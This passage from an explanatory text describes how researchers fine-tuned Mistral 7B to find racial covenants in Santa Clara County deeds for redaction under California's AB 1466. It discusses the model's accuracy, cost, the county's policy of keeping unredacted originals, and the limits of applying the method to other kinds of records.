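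A racial covenant can still do harm even though it is unenforceable. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a man in Richmond, Virginia, who pointed to one in 2002 when he refused to sell his home to a Black woman. California had let owners ask for a clause's removal since 1999, but few did, so in 2021 the state passed AB 1466, which gives the job to its 58 counties. Under the text published by FindLaw, each county recorder, the official who keeps property records, must find the unlawful clauses and black them out in a new copy of the deed. The county's lawyers must approve each redaction, and the recorder must keep the unredacted original.

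Santa Clara County has 24 million property records, which run to 84 million pages. In a 2022 trial, two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 racial covenants. Reading the whole collection at a page a minute would take one person about 700 years of full-time work. Los Angeles County hired a company to search its records over seven years for $8 million.

### Tuning a model to find the clauses

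*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Stanford and Princeton worked with the county on a faster method. They limited the search to 5.2 million pages, mostly typewritten deeds from 1902 to 1980. They left out earlier deeds because OCR software could not read the handwriting, and later ones because those contain private details such as Social Security numbers.

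To make training examples, the team searched for pages with racial terms common in covenants and paid annotators to mark the clauses. They added deeds from Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania to vary the wording in the training data. They then trained a model, checked its output by hand, and used the corrected output in the next round of training. This produced 3,801 labelled pages, 2,987 of which contained a covenant.

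The model was the open-weight Mistral 7B. The team used about 80% of the labelled pages to tune a small set of added parameters, on a single graphics processor, and tested the result on 739 others. They reported two measures:

precision = covenant pages correctly flagged / all pages flagged

recall = covenant pages correctly flagged / all covenant pages

Low precision wastes the lawyers' time, and low recall leaves covenants in the records.

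| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for racial terms | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| The same, allowing for misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with instructions only | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5, with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Tuned Mistral 7B | 100% | 99.4% |

Keyword searches for racial covenants had trouble with bad scans and with words like "white", which is also a surname and part of many street names. GPT-3.5 sometimes produced clauses that weren't in the deeds, but a current model might do well without any tuning.

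The perfect precision score does not rule out many false alarms in the full collection. About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand in the full collection. With only about 200 pages without a covenant, the test could easily have missed a false alarm rate of 1%. Across 5.2 million pages, that rate would produce about 52,000 false alarms, or about seven for every deed with a real covenant.

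The full search turned up a new kind of mistake. Some deeds from the 1970s contain "fair housing" clauses, which forbid owners to discriminate by race. The training data contained no such clauses, and the model flagged them as covenants. Arnett and colleagues had the reverse problem when they applied a filter built for the modern web to old newspapers. Surani and colleagues excluded any result in which the model's confidence was below 75%, and any clause with the phrase "fair housing". They then checked a random sample of 200 remaining results and found two errors, which puts precision in real use at about 99%. This is better evidence than the original test.

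Recall is harder to confirm, because someone would have to read a very large sample of unflagged pages to find the few covenants the model missed. The team also found most of its examples by searching for racial terms, so the 99.4% figure may overstate recall for clauses without them. Surani and colleagues cite a Detroit covenant that barred buyers who "would be injurious to the locality". In 1927 Michigan's Supreme Court accepted that this meant Black people. Human readers can miss such wording too, and the model found some oddly phrased covenants that they had overlooked.

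### Cost, and the number of homes

The model went through the 5.2 million pages in six days for $258. Surani and colleagues estimate that people would have needed 86,667 hours and cost about $1.4 million at California's minimum wage. GPT-3.5 with two examples would have cost $13,634.

The $258 seems to cover only the language model. Converting the scans to text took another 215 hours on four graphics processors, which might add about $1,500 at the same hourly rate. Neither figure includes the cost of the annotators, the lawyers or the researchers, who had been working with the county since October 2022. Other counties can avoid much of that expense because the team released the tuned model for free. Even with generous estimates for these additional costs, the search was far cheaper than reading every page.

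It found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants, recorded between 1907 and 1974. One deed can cover many homes, such as all 196 in Palo Alto's Southgate neighbourhood, so the team also counted building lots on old survey maps:

| Type of covenant | Lots |
|---|---|
| 412 covenants that each cover a whole neighbourhood | 18,871 |
| Covenants on several lots | 5,354 |
| Covenants on one lot | 5,612 |
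| Lots counted twice | −5,315 |
| Total | 24,522 |

The county had 92,315 homes in 1950, so covenants applied to roughly one in four. This figure is imprecise because some lots later held several homes and others may have stayed empty. Surani and colleagues raise the estimate to one in three in the version published in 2026.

Deeds also name the seller, so the team could see who had put the covenants in them. Ten developers appear to have been responsible for about a third of the covenants. The City of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold at least 50 burial plots for white people only, although historians usually describe covenants as a private substitute for the racial zoning that the Supreme Court had banned in 1917. An archivist would recognise tracing covenants to their sellers as a use of provenance. The same clauses pooled without names or dates would still have shown that the county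 was segregated, but not who had arranged it.

### Blacking out a clause and keeping it

The model replaced only the search for covenants. County staff look at each page it flags, highlight the clause and send it to the county's lawyers, who approve the redaction, ask for corrections or reject it. By the time of the 2025 paper, lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants.

Carol Rose, a legal scholar who has written a history of racial covenants, objected to mass redaction in 2020. She said the clauses are gone once officials take them out of the books, and compared this to Stalin deleting a rival. Surani and colleagues agree that this would be a good argument against redaction alone, but the county keeps every original, so historians can still read the clauses that home buyers no longer have to sign. The archivist in the police example did much the same when she moved "Sexual deviants"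 to a note.

A developer training a model on these deeds would need both the original and redacted versions, which she could label. A model trained only on the redacted copies would learn from an archive in which the covenants appeared never to have existed, a problem similar to the one Arnett and colleagues created by rewriting racist newspaper articles. If the model were trained only on the originals, it might include a racial covenant when drafting a new deed.

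Counties have approached the work differently. In its *Restrictive Covenant Program Implementation Plan*, Sacramento County proposes to search about 23 million documents with OCR and redaction software it already has. Yolo County (2026) reported in March that it had modified 1,172 documents, which affected about 8,187 parcels.

### Why it worked, and where it wouldn't

Racial covenants are unusually easy to find because they had to be explicit. A seller who wanted a court to enforce one generally had to write the restriction in words a judge would understand. Few people had any such reason to spell out their other prejudices. For example, a newspaper could leave out servants' obituaries without printing anything that a researcher could now search for.

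The county also had a legal definition of what it was looking for, and lawyers with the authority to settle doubtful cases. The team searched only for racial restrictions, although California also bans restrictions based on religion, family status and other characteristics. It came across one deed that allows a building "to be occupied by only one family", which may or may not be unlawful. Most norms have no definition. No law establishes how blunt an order at Enron had to be to count as a display of power, and Arnett and colleagues struggled to score a newspaper column about skipping rope.

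Finally, every deed has a date and a place in a known series. The team used this information to decide which decades to search and to help understand the false alarms from the 1970s. By contrast, many of Harvard's library books lack a usable date, and a stereotype on a web page could be a week old or a quotation from 1933.

A covenant's effects can also outlast it in records that don't mention it, such as sale prices. A bank might train a model to value houses using Santa Clara County's sale prices since 1950. If covenants helped to keep some neighbourhoods white and expensive, they account for part of the difference in prices, and the model will learn that part too. Redacting all 7,500 deeds would not change the prices. To estimate the covenants' effect, the bank would have to compare neighbourhoods that had them with otherwise similar ones that didn't, which the team's map now makes possible.
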